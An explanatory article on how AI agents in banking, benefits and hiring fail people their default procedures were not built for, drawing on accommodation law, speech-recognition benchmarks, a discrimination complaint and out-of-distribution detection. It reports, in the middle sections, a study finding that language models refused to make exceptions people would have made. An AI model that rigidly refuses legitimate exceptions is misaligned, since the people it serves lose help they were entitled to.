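# How an AI agent should handle people its default procedure was not designed for

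## What it means to fall outside a default procedure

An AI agent that answers a bank's telephone line, screens job applicants or takes claims for a public benefit follows a default procedure, which is the set of steps, questions and rules it uses unless something makes it depart from them. The people who write such a procedure usually have in mind a user who hears and speaks easily, has a first name and a last name, lives at one address, and wants one of the things that customers commonly want. Nearly everyone differs from this user in some way, and the difference is usually harmless. A person falls outside the default procedure when the difference means that the agent can carry out every step correctly and still give that person a wrong result or none.

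If the agent keeps applying the procedure to someone it doesn't fit, the result is a forced standard path. This failure is easy to overlook because it can happen without any malfunction. Disability accommodation and selective prediction both bear on what the agent should do instead. An accommodation is a change in an organisation's usual way of doing things that gives a disabled person an equal opportunity, and many legal systems impose a duty to make one. Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some cases and decline the rest.

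### Where the default procedure comes from

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are functions that look something up or change something (find an order, cancel a card), and runs it in a loop. The model reasons about the request, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has finished the task, failed, or needs more from the user. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents at the digital bank Nubank and reports that a customer-support agent usually has between five and fifteen tools.

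The operator, the business or public body that deploys the agent, supplies the procedure mostly through the system prompt, a text that the model receives along with the conversation and that the user often cannot see. At Nubank, this prompt covers the agent's role, its compliance limits, response templates, a description of each tool, and what the bank calls routines. A routine is a standard operating procedure for human staff, rewritten as ordered steps for the agent. When a customer's card has not arrived, the agent greets the customer and frames the case, retrieves the delivery data, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a new card if the matter is still unresolved.

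*Beyond IVR* (2026), a study of how well support agents keep to business rules, compares two ways of giving an agent its default procedure. In one, a single prompt contains the whole procedure as if-then statements, along with every tool. In the other, a control program gives the agent one step at a time and replaces its instructions and available tools at each transition. The stepwise design avoids overloading the model with text and makes it more likely to follow the policy reliably. But it probably also makes it harder to help someone the procedure does not fit. An agent that has only the instructions and tools for the current step may be unable to do anything else, even if the underlying model correctly identifies the caller's problem.

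These procedures centre on common cases partly because such cases make up most of the volume, and partly because of how operators measure success. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), a Canadian guide to the risks that statistical systems pose for unusual people, points out that a single average score rewards good performance on common cases, since those contribute most to it. An agent that served 98 typical callers in every hundred and failed the other two would score 98 per cent. Tests can also favour regular cases. In *τ-bench* (2024), an early test of customer-service agents, a simulated user (a language model that plays the customer) receives an identity, an intent and preferences chosen so that the policy allows only one outcome. This makes scoring simple but leaves out customers for whom the policy has no good outcome.

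Some of the people a procedure excludes are also missing from the data used to evaluate it. *Phone-only support leaves some disabled people out*, by the accessibility trainer Nicolas Steenhout (2026), describes a client who concluded from an exit survey that customers were better off with telephone support. Customers who could not use the telephone never saw the survey. Steenhout adds that a caller who hangs up because the agent cannot understand them may lower the average call time, which can make the exclusion look like a gain in efficiency.

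There are still good reasons to have default procedures. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that firm rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. Manipulation is a particular concern for a bank, because an agent that relaxes its checks for anyone with a plausible story will also relax them for a fraudster. The drawback, according to the same document, is that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation".

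### Three kinds of misfit

A person can fall outside a default procedure in three ways, which call for different remedies. The person may be unable to use the channel, their circumstances may not fit the form, or applying the rule in their case may not serve its purpose.

A deaf caller cannot use a voice-only line, though the request itself may be entirely ordinary. Sometimes the operator creates the misfit by changing the channel. In Aculab's *A Voice Biometrics system that works with non-verbal speakers*, a customer with cerebral palsy describes a bank that "improved" its telephone service by replacing a keypad menu with speech recognition. Aculab sells voice technology and has an interest in the problem, but the sequence of events is simple enough. The bank changed its equipment while the customer's abilities stayed the same. A person with a speech impairment, writing in GESMV's *Can You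 Hear Me Now?*, reports that automated lines fail to interpret a repeated request and then either transfer the call or hang up. Some companies then charge extra because a human handled the call.

Access to a channel is also a matter of degree. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on simulated calls to shops, airlines and telephone companies. With clear American speech and a quiet line, the agents completed 31 to 51 per cent of the tasks. With varied accents, noise and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38 per cent. Accents reduced performance more than any other single factor, but the effect differed greatly between agents. xAI's agent performed 38 per cent worse than under clean conditions, while Google's was nearly unaffected. Whether a speaker can use the line may therefore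 depend on which company's model the operator bought.

In the second situation, the channel works for the person, but the procedure has no place for their true answers. Someone with a single name has to fill in a form with two compulsory name fields. Someone with no fixed address asks for a replacement card, but the agent needs a street address to send it to. In hiring, a system that handles unbroken careers well may have trouble with an applicant whose disability has left gaps in their employment record.

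Names are the best-measured example. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls in six languages and measured how often agents from OpenAI and Google found the caller's account by an exact lookup. They succeeded in 81 to 85 per cent of English calls, 60 to 74 per cent of Mandarin calls and 26 to 56 per cent of Korean calls. The Mandarin and Korean callers had the correct name, with the family name first, but the agents often entered it in that order into a lookup that expected the given name first. In Mandarin, the lookup could fail even after the caller had correctly spelled the name in Roman letters. The study compared whole localised systems, so name order cannot account for all of the gap. But speaking a language other than English was not enough by itself to cause trouble, since overall task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within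 3.2 percentage points of English.

Sometimes a rule plainly applies to a case, but applying it defeats the reason for having it. Suppose a shop refunds money only to the card that paid, so that thieves cannot turn stolen goods into cash. A customer whose bank has since closed that card account will never get the refund, and withholding it will not have prevented any theft. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a milder case, in which an operator tells the agent to respond only in formal English and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English whatever the user writes. Askell and Carlsmith advise the agent to consider what the operator would most plausibly want and, if the context gives no clue, perhaps to answer formally in both languages.

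This is the hardest misfit for an agent to handle, because the agent must know what a rule is for, and operators do not always explain. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) found that off-the-shelf language models overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions that people would have made. Those models are now old, and the finding does not show how often the newest ones do the same. But it is evidence against assuming that a model able to discuss a rule's purpose will act on that purpose.

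These cases need different remedies. A deaf caller needs another channel, a customer with one name needs a form that accepts it, and the customer with the closed account needs someone with the authority to make an exception. Confusing these needs does harm. For example, an agent that treats the deaf caller as someone seeking an exception to a security policy will be suspicious of a person who only wants to type.

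### Who falls outside

Disability is the best-studied reason people fall outside a default procedure. Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025- Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines a disability as an impairment or functional limitation that, "in interaction with a barrier", keeps someone from taking part in society fully and on equal terms. On this definition, a barrier such as a time limit or a voice-only line can be part of what makes someone disabled, and the operator can remove it. Disabled people also differ greatly from one another, so a second fixed procedure "for disabled customers" would still not fit some of them.

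Dialect and language matter too, as the voice tests show, and so do circumstances unrelated to identity, such as a recent bereavement or a house fire that destroyed every document. The evidence on age is weaker than it first looks. *τ²-Bench* (2025) tested agents running on four models from that year with simulated customers who needed technical help from a phone company. The agents tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian. But the librarian was also anxious and knew little about technology, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of age. When the simulated customer had no described personality, the agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

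### An invented example: the lost bank card

In an invented example, a bank's voice agent replaces lost cards. When a caller asks for a replacement, the agent requests a passphrase and waits eight seconds. If it detects no answer in that time, it repeats the request. It ends the call if the third request also gets no answer in time.

A customer who has lost a card calls this line and talks through a speech-generating device, which speaks the words its user selects by touch, eye movement or switch. The customer knows the passphrase, but selecting it takes longer than eight seconds. The first prompt times out before the customer finishes. The second prompt interrupts the device as it begins to speak, the third also times out, and the call ends. The customer has no new card, and someone else may have the old one.

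The agent can't distinguish this silence from that of a caller who has forgotten the passphrase or an impostor who never knew it. This looks like a channel misfit, but the rule is also failing its purpose, because the passphrase exists to establish who is calling and this caller could establish that. The eight-second limit serves a lesser purpose, perhaps keeping lines free or giving an impostor less time to search for the answer.

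The timing problem also arises outside the example. *It's Complicated* (2026), on AI in communication aids, notes that people who use such aids can struggle with turn-taking in conversation. The accessibility consultancy CANAXESS, in *Accessible voice UX*, warns that a single fixed pause setting is unlikely to work in every context and that repeated prompts to "say that again" can trap people in a cycle of misunderstanding. Storing the passphrase in the device beforehand would let the customer answer in time, but anyone who picked up the device could then play it.

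### What the agent can do

An agent facing a possible misfit has five responses open to it:

- It can proceed with the default procedure, which is right when the difference turns out not to matter.
- It can ask a clarifying question. The bank's agent might ask whether the caller needs more time and accept a single key press as the answer.
- It can offer an alternative route, meaning another way to reach the same result, such as entering a code on the keypad or confirming the request in the bank's app.
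- It can hand over, passing the case to a human along with whatever it has already learned.
- It can say plainly that it cannot help, and where the person can find help.

An agent that cannot help a caller should say so rather than cut the caller off. Askell and Carlsmith write that the model should by default be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and that operators may not override this. They also want the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they consider needless questions a fault.

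Proceeding is also a choice, though it rarely looks like one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that whenever an agent calls a tool, generates a response or commits a change, it has implicitly chosen to act rather than ask a human for guidance. By that account, the bank's agent made this choice three times, once with each prompt.

### Abstaining, coverage and calibration

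An agent abstains when it declines to decide or act on a case instead of giving an unreliable answer. It can abstain by handing the case over or by admitting that it cannot help. An agent that takes an alternative route is not abstaining, because it still completes the task.

Coverage is the share of cases on which a system acts rather than abstains, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 calls, passes 100 to staff and handles 900 itself, 855 correctly. Its coverage is 90 per cent and its selective accuracy is 95 per cent. Operators can usually increase one by accepting less of the other. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise customers' satisfaction with its agent by sending hard cases and frustrated users straight to human staff, but that the agent then resolves a smaller share of cases alone. Neither measure shows who the 100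 callers passed to staff were, or whether anyone helped them.

An agent can abstain sensibly only if it has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. If it is overconfident, it will act when it should have stopped. Good calibration on average can hide large errors in particular areas. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' confidence from how readily they escalated. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the inferred confidence averaged 80 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 78 per cent. Yet in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low (on loan approvals) and as much as 27 points too high (on judging toxic comments). A bank that knows only the average therefore has little basis for deciding how far to trust the agent's confidence with an unusual customer.

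A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases on which a system was trained or designed. OCAD University calls a person in this position an outlier, meaning someone whose data lies outside, or at the edge of, the examples from which a model learned. The system is more likely to make an inaccurate decision about such a person. Someone who is out-of-distribution for the model often also falls outside the operator's procedure, but either can happen without the other. A language model's training data may include many texts about people with only one name, yet the operator's form may still require two. A speech recogniser may correctly transcribe every word a caller says even if its training data did not include the caller's accent.

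## What disability accommodation requires and why an exception can be owed

When a procedure doesn't fit someone because of a disability, many legal systems do not let the organization dismiss the case as too rare to justify a change. A bank, for example, may have to adapt its telephone line for the customer with the speech-generating device. The United States has especially detailed official guidance on what an employer must do under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) when someone needs a change. This guidance concerns jobs, while other parts of the Act cover customers and users of public services, but it is useful well beyond hiring because it gives a step-by-step procedure for handling exceptions.

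### Accommodation as a procedure

The procedure normally starts with a request, which can be very informal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the Act against private employers. According to the EEOC's *Requesting Reasonable Accommodation*, a person may ask in "plain English" and need not mention the ADA or use the phrase "reasonable accommodation". The EEOC's example is an employee who tells a supervisor that medical treatment is making it hard to get to work on time. The employee hasn't explicitly asked for anything, but the employer must respond because the employee has described a difficulty and given a medical reason for it.

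The same rule applies when software assesses applicants. The EEOC explains in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software* (2022) that an applicant requests an accommodation by telling the employer that a medical condition may make a test hard to take or worsen the result. Telling the company that runs the test has the same effect, and the employer is likely to be responsible even if that company never passes the message on. The EEOC was writing about software vendors, but by the same reasoning an applicant who mentions such a difficulty to an AI hiring agent has probably told the employer.

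A request for accommodation should start a conversation about what would work, known as the interactive process. The Georgia Department of Administrative Services (2026) describes its stages as understanding the person's need, exploring solutions, and choosing and implementing one. The ADA prescribes no particular form for this process. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* describes only an informal process to clarify what the applicant needs.

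Some conversation is usually necessary because neither side knows enough alone. In one of the EEOC's examples, an applicant with limited manual dexterity faces a timed knowledge test that requires a keyboard. The applicant knows that they can answer aloud, and the employer knows that the test is meant to measure knowledge, not typing. Together, these facts make a spoken version an obvious solution. If the employer cannot make the original test accessible, it must consider a different test of the same knowledge.

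According to the EEOC's *What must an employer do after receiving a request for reasonable accommodation*, an employer who wrongly fails to accommodate someone may still avoid punitive damages, and some compensatory damages, by showing that it took part in the conversation about accommodation in good faith.

An employer may sometimes provide a different accommodation from the one the person asked for, but it has to work. In its general guidance, *Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship Under the Americans with Disabilities Act*, the EEOC directs investigators to ask why the employer chose the substitute and why it believes the substitute was effective.

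An employer can refuse a change that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. According to FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Guidelines on Reasonable Accomodation*, whether a hardship is undue depends on the employer's resources, so a cost that excuses a small shop may not excuse a national bank. An employer also never has to lower its production standards or remove an essential function of the job, so the applicant in the keyboard example still has to know the answers.

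Finally, the law limits what the employer may ask. Before making a conditional job offer, an employer may not ask questions that are likely to reveal a disability, and it can break this rule even if the applicant has no disability. However, if an applicant requests an accommodation and the need is not obvious, the employer may ask for reasonable medical documentation, which it must keep confidential and separate from the personnel file. The employer may also describe the hiring process to all applicants and ask whether they will need an accommodation to complete it. A hiring agent can therefore ask, "Will you need any changes to take this video interview?" but should not ask, "Do you have a disability?"

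An agent that followed this procedure would treat a remark such as "my condition makes typing slow" as a request for accommodation. It would stop the clock, ask what would help, arrange a change or find someone who could, and check that the change had worked. Confidentiality may be harder, because if one agent both discusses the accommodation and scores the interview, the medical details can be in the text it uses for scoring. An operator could avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate agents and telling the scoring agent only what change was agreed.

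### Duties that arise before anyone asks

Under American rules, according to FindLaw, an employer has no obligation to accommodate someone until it learns of the need. The rule is not absolute, since EEOC investigators ask whether an employer should have acted without a request. But a duty that depends on a request works badly when the barrier also prevents the person from making the request. The customer with the speech-generating device could explain the problem in one sentence, but the bank's line hangs up before the device can speak it.

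UK law requires service providers to plan ahead for disabled people. *The Anticipatory Reasonable Adjustment Duty* (2021) traces this duty from the Disability Discrimination Act 1995 to the Equality Act 2010. Section 20 of the 2010 Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Reasonable adjustments, services and schools*, contains three requirements. The first applies when a "provision, criterion or practice" puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, and another concerns auxiliary aids, which can include assistive technology. Service providers owe these duties to disabled people generally, so they have to look for barriers before a particular customer runs into one. An eight-second limit on answering is a practice, and the bank should have considered who cannot answer that quickly before it opened the line.

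The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, explains the Act in a statutory code. Capsticks' *The EHRC's Updated Services Code is now in force* (2026) dates the current version to 5 August 2026. The EHRC notes in its *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026) that avoiding discrimination does not necessarily mean treating everybody the same way, and that a provider will sometimes have to deliver a service differently. Courts in England, Wales and Scotland must take relevant parts of the code into account, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*.

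*The Anticipatory Reasonable Adjustment Duty* concludes that the duty has had important successes but has struggled to fulfil its practical potential. One likely reason is that planning for people who have not yet appeared is easy to postpone.

The two countries' rules are not fully comparable, because the American rules described here govern employers and the British duty covers services. American public bodies can also be liable for how a whole system treats disabled people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), a civil rights organisation, reported such a ruling in September 2026. It had represented people on parole and supervised release in Washington, D.C., who can be sent back to jail for missing a single appointment. A federal court held that the responsible agencies had broken disability law by systematically failing to consider and accommodate disabled people.

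For an AI agent, a duty to plan ahead falls mostly on the operator. The bank would have to build a longer time limit, a keypad option and a text channel before the agent took its first call. The agent would then have to offer these without waiting for the caller to use the right words, for instance by mentioning the keypad after the first silence. Requests would still be necessary, because no operator can foresee every combination of impairment, device and circumstance. A duty to respond to requests helps some of the people the planning missed, provided they can reach someone to ask.

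### What remains of the 2022 guidance on hiring software

In May 2022 the Justice Department and the EEOC each published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring algorithms. The Justice Department addressed state and local government employers, while the EEOC addressed private and federal ones. Neither document created new law. Both focused on "screening out", which happens when a disability lowers someone's result on a test or other criterion and the person loses a job opportunity because of it. This is unlawful if the person could do the essential parts of the job, with an accommodation where the law requires one.

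One of the EEOC's examples is a chatbot that rejects every applicant with a significant gap in their employment history, including someone who stopped working for medical treatment. In another, a business requires a score of 90 per cent on a video game that tests memory. A blind applicant with an excellent memory cannot play the game and so fails. The game may be a well-validated measure of memory for most people, but the EEOC says this does not make it accurate for the blind applicant.

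The usual check for racial or sex bias is to compare average results between groups. That does not solve this problem either, because one person may do badly on a test that other disabled people pass easily. The Justice Department adds that a tool designed to avoid discriminating against blind applicants may still discriminate against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

The EEOC removed its document from its website in January 2025. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that on 21 March 2026 the link to the document led to an error page, and only a landing page with broken links remained. It is less clear whether the EEOC has formally withdrawn the document. HR Dive, a trade publication, described the agency's AI documents as rescinded, but a spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias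 efforts* said the agency was reviewing them. Either way, employers can no longer rely on the document as the EEOC's published advice.

The Justice Department's guidance was still on its website in July 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. It directs readers to the missing EEOC document for more detail. The EEOC's general guidance on accommodation, which predates AI hiring tools, also remains online and stays in effect "until rescinded or superseded".

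None of this changed the ADA, and the EEOC still enforces it. Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year* lists ADA accommodation duties as one focus of the lawsuits the agency filed that year. *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter* (Romero, 2026) describes one such allegation, that a deaf applicant arrived for orientation at UPS but the interpreter never came. An employer that uses an AI agent for hiring therefore has nearly the same obligations as in 2022, but less official help understanding them.

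### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the financial software company Intuit for five tax seasons. The complaint also names HireVue, whose video interview platform Intuit used. The allegations below come from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination*. If they are true, D.K.'s request for accommodation went wrong at almost every stage.

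D.K. first asked Intuit for human captioning when her job was answering customers' tax questions. Trained captioners transcribe speech live, much more accurately than software does. Intuit refused, so she used automatic captions. Customers rated her highly, but one of her performance scores was unexpectedly low. The scoring software compared her words with a script, misheard her deaf accent, and reported departures she had not made. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done about the measurement, and Intuit moved her from telephone calls to text chat. She received a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a role supporting a team of about 400 tax associates.

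In 2023 D.K. warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair said the team would look into it, but D.K. never heard of any action. The next spring, encouraged by her manager, she applied to become a seasonal manager. On 21 June 2024 Intuit emailed her an invitation to a HireVue interview. The email gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations.

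HireVue's platform plays recorded questions and instructions aloud, so D.K. asked for human captioning. She did not ask for a sign language interpreter because, in her experience, Intuit's interpreters could not handle complex tax concepts. She also feared that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances. Intuit did not agree to human captioning and told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software.

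According to the complaint, D.K. found no option to turn on subtitles when she started the interview. In her own account, *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace* (2025), she writes that subtitles were missing for some of the content. Either way, she had to rely on Google Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions.

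Intuit rejected D.K. on 13 August 2024. Six weeks later she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers, adapt her communication style to different audiences, and "practice active listening". She believed HireVue's automated analysis had generated this feedback.

Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing D.K., listed no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, in November 2025, and no ruling or settlement has been publicly reported since.

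Friedman's denial affects only part of the case. The complaint cites research in which speech recognition systems got, on average, half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If no such system helped score D.K.'s answers, that research cannot explain the rejection. But the captioning claim does not depend on how the interview was scored. Intuit offered a substitute for the accommodation D.K. had requested, and by her account the substitute did not work. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake if it read in the product documentation that subtitles are available, told the applicant so, and closed the request without checking whether the subtitles appeared.

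On 6 October 2026 the ACLU asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells a hiring test called Emotify. The test asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that it closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism, so it may screen out qualified autistic applicants and amount to a medical examination before a job offer. If the ACLU is right, an agent could break the rule against medical questions by giving such a test, even if it never asks about health.

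### The right to be an exception

Accommodation law protects people whose misfit comes from a disability. It does not help a customer with only one name or an applicant whose documents burned in a house fire. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose a broader right that would cover them, though it is not part of existing law. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule, such as a model that scores loan applicants, suits a particular person, however accurate it is overall. Before making a decision that harms someone, the decision-maker should take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, and should take more care when the harm is more serious.

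A system can have a good average score and still fail unusual people. Cen and Raghavan add that averages shape the rule itself, because developers commonly train a model to reduce its average error. Human decision-makers generalise too, but their mistakes vary, so an applicant whom one employer overlooks may impress another. If many employers use the same software, it can reject the same applicant at all of them.

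Developers usually don't know who the exceptions are, so they can't correct the rule for them. People can be exceptions because the training data contains too few similar cases, because the model is too simple, or because conditions have changed since training. Sometimes the model lacks a relevant fact. Cen and Raghavan describe a computer science department that selects graduate students by undergraduate subject and grades alone. It may reject a qualified applicant who studied something else and then gained relevant experience at work.

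Collecting more information about each person reduces uncertainty but cannot eliminate it. A student's results will depend partly on future events, such as whether they get tutoring or take a part-time job. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of confining a newborn for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. Most people would think the prediction far too uncertain to justify the harm, however much data the model had about the baby.

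A decision can therefore violate the right even if it turns out to be correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would sometimes choose the correct sentence, but the method would still be indefensible. Conversely, a lender that took appropriate care may still make a mistake, and the mistake alone does not show that it violated anyone's right.

Cen and Raghavan argue that the right to be an exception does not require individual review of every decision, which they agree is impossible. If an agent took 100,000 calls a day, giving each call one minute of human attention would take almost 1,700 hours. In their view, a cursory check is enough where little harm can result. Where the harm could be severe, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until it has good grounds to think otherwise.

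People also could not overturn a decision just because they disliked it. Cen and Raghavan suggest one procedure in which the person would first have to show that the decision-maker had failed to deal properly with the potential harm, the person's circumstances or the uncertainty. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or disproportionately harmed others. The person could then try to show that a workable alternative existed. The decision-maker's defence resembles undue hardship in accommodation law, and it limits how much attention people can demand under the right.

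This is a good answer to the problem of volume, but it depends on knowing how much harm a decision could do, and Cen and Raghavan leave measuring harm to other work. Harm also varies by person. A delayed bank card inconveniences someone with a second account but is an emergency for someone without one. If the bank classifies card replacement as low-risk for everybody, its agent will take too little care with the customers who most need the card. The agent may have to learn something about the caller before judging how much care is due.

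Conversational agents make that care cheaper. Cen and Raghavan wrote that most data-driven rules accept only fixed inputs, whereas a judge can take account of an unexpected fact. An agent built on a language model can also receive an unexpected fact, and it can ask about a person's situation in a few seconds. It may still refuse to depart from the rule, as the older models in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* usually did. The operator also has to guard against false claims. But the expense of human review does not excuse a bank's agent from asking a silent caller to press a key if they need more time.

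## How an agent can notice that the procedure does not fit

A bank's agent will offer a silent caller more time only if something suggests that the caller may need it. The clue can be something the caller says, a step that keeps failing, a fact the procedure has no place for, an input unlike those the system was built on, or a drop in the agent's confidence as it works. Each signal misses some people, so an agent that relies on only one will force the people it misses through the standard procedure.

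### What the person says

The most useful signal is a direct statement from the person, because it can include the remedy. Someone who says "I use a device to talk, so please wait" tells the agent both what is wrong and what to do about it. Most people will be less clear, so the agent has to recognise that "I already typed that twice" and "it won't take my name" are also reports that the procedure does not fit.

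Many people don't say when a procedure doesn't fit them. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University, observes in *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), an interview on the podcast This is HCD, that people are less willing to identify themselves as disabled where doing so brings stigma. Others don't think of themselves as disabled, don't know that they can ask for a change, or can't submit the request before the channel closes.

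Disclosure also reduces a person's privacy. Treviranus, in *We Count*, a talk from the COVID-19 pandemic, says that people who must request special treatment trade their privacy for the service. Removing names from the records protects them less than it protects other customers, because very unusual needs can be enough to identify someone.

### When a step keeps failing

An agent that has rejected the same answer three times can try something else without knowing why the answer failed. The caller doesn't have to disclose anything, and the operator only has to add a counter for failed attempts. The counter should cover the whole conversation, since a caller may fail the passphrase, the address lookup and the date of birth once each. An impostor would also fail repeatedly, so repeated failure justifies offering another way to answer but not dropping the security check.

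This signal comes only after the caller has struggled, and it never comes if the caller hangs up at the first failure. It also requires the agent to detect that a step has failed, which it often can't do in speech recognition.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) tested eight commercial services on 17 and 18 September 2025. Dysarthria is speech impaired by weak or poorly controlled muscles. The test used 732 recorded utterances of at least three words from eight North American speakers with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a progressive nerve disease. No service had a chance to adapt to a speaker.

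The main measure was word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. One speaker said, "The misguided souls have lost their way." OpenAI's GPT-4o transcribed this as "The soldiers have lost." That is one substitution and three omissions in seven words, a word error rate of 57 per cent.

| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Word error rate, best to worst service |
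|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9 to 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7 to 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8 to 68.8% |

A wrong transcript can still be a grammatical sentence, such as "The soldiers have lost", with nothing in it to show an agent that the recogniser failed. An empty transcript would be a clear warning, but the eight services returned only 14 of these in roughly 2,270 attempts to transcribe severely dysarthric speech, even though the error rate was 100 per cent in more than a quarter of those attempts. Of 1,857 transcripts with at least half the words wrong, only 23 scored highly on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to what the speaker had said.

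Asking GPT-4o for a word-for-word English transcript reduced its error rate on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1 to 52.9 per cent, mostly because the model stopped switching into other languages. The same instruction did not help Google's Gemini models.

Four speakers are too few to establish an error rate for everyone with severe dysarthria, especially when the average across the services was 49 per cent for one speaker and 78 per cent for another. Newer services may do better. But the results are strong evidence that an agent should not treat a fluent transcript as proof that it heard correctly. Alsayegh and Masood recommend confirming the transcript with the speaker, offering other forms of input, and adjusting both according to how well recognition has worked. They left out one- and two-word utterances, so their test does not show whether a spoken "yes" would be recognised. A key press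 would be a safer way to confirm.

Disfluent speech, which includes repeated sounds, pauses and false starts, causes a different problem. *VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 speech models on 2,300 spoken questions, first in fluent synthetic speech and then with nine kinds of disruption, including background noise. On average, the models kept 82 per cent of their accuracy on fluent speech. A two-stage system, in which Whisper transcribed the speech and GPT-4o answered from the transcript, kept 95 per cent. Human raters scored 97 per cent, but they only judged whether the meaning was clear and did not answer the questions.

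The models kept 95 per cent of their accuracy when the speech repeated whole words, 72 per cent when it repeated the first sound of a word, as in "ca-ca-capital", and 65 per cent when the repeated sounds could fall anywhere in a word. Some people who stutter repeat sounds like this. With pauses, the models kept 90 per cent. But even in the severe setting, Liu and colleagues inserted pauses of no more than 0.9 seconds, so the results don't show how the models would handle a caller who needs ten seconds to compose a reply on a speech-generating device.

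### Facts that contradict the procedure

Sometimes a fact that comes up in the conversation contradicts one of the procedure's assumptions. The caller may have no last name, the building at the only address on file may have burned down last week, or the card that should receive the refund may belong to a closed account. An agent built on a language model is well placed to notice this because it can compare what the caller says with what the next step requires. This works best if the operator has written the assumptions down. If the instruction "Send the refund to the original card" is followed by "this assumes that the card account is still open", the agent has a specific condition to check.

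An agent will miss the contradiction if nobody mentions the fact or the form hides it. For example, a customer with one name who has met this problem before may type the name twice, or put a full stop in the second box. The form accepts the entry, and the bank records a false name that may not match the customer's passport later.

### Inputs unlike the known cases

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. It usually works alongside a component with a fixed set of answers, such as a classifier that sorts calls into "lost card", "balance" and "complaint".

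The simplest score is the probability of the classifier's top answer. For each category k the classifier produces a number fₖ, called a logit, and a formula known as softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(fₙ))

The score s is the largest of these probabilities, and the detector flags the input if s is at or below a threshold δ. If δ is 0.7, a call with logits of 4, 1 and 0 passes because its top probability is 0.94. The detector flags a call with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, whose top probability is 0.40. The score works because familiar inputs tend to have higher top probabilities than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* and warned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence.

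Another family of scores measures distance from known data. Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts the input into a list of numbers called features, and inputs that the network treats alike have similar features. *CORE* (2026) describes two common versions. One finds the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest known example. The other, called the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input's features z lie from the centre μ of the nearest category, adjusted for how much the known examples normally vary:

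d² = smallest value over all categories of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ describes the normal variation. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If callers take 3 seconds to reply on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, a 9-second reply has a distance of 6. If the standard deviation were 10 seconds, the same reply would be unremarkable.

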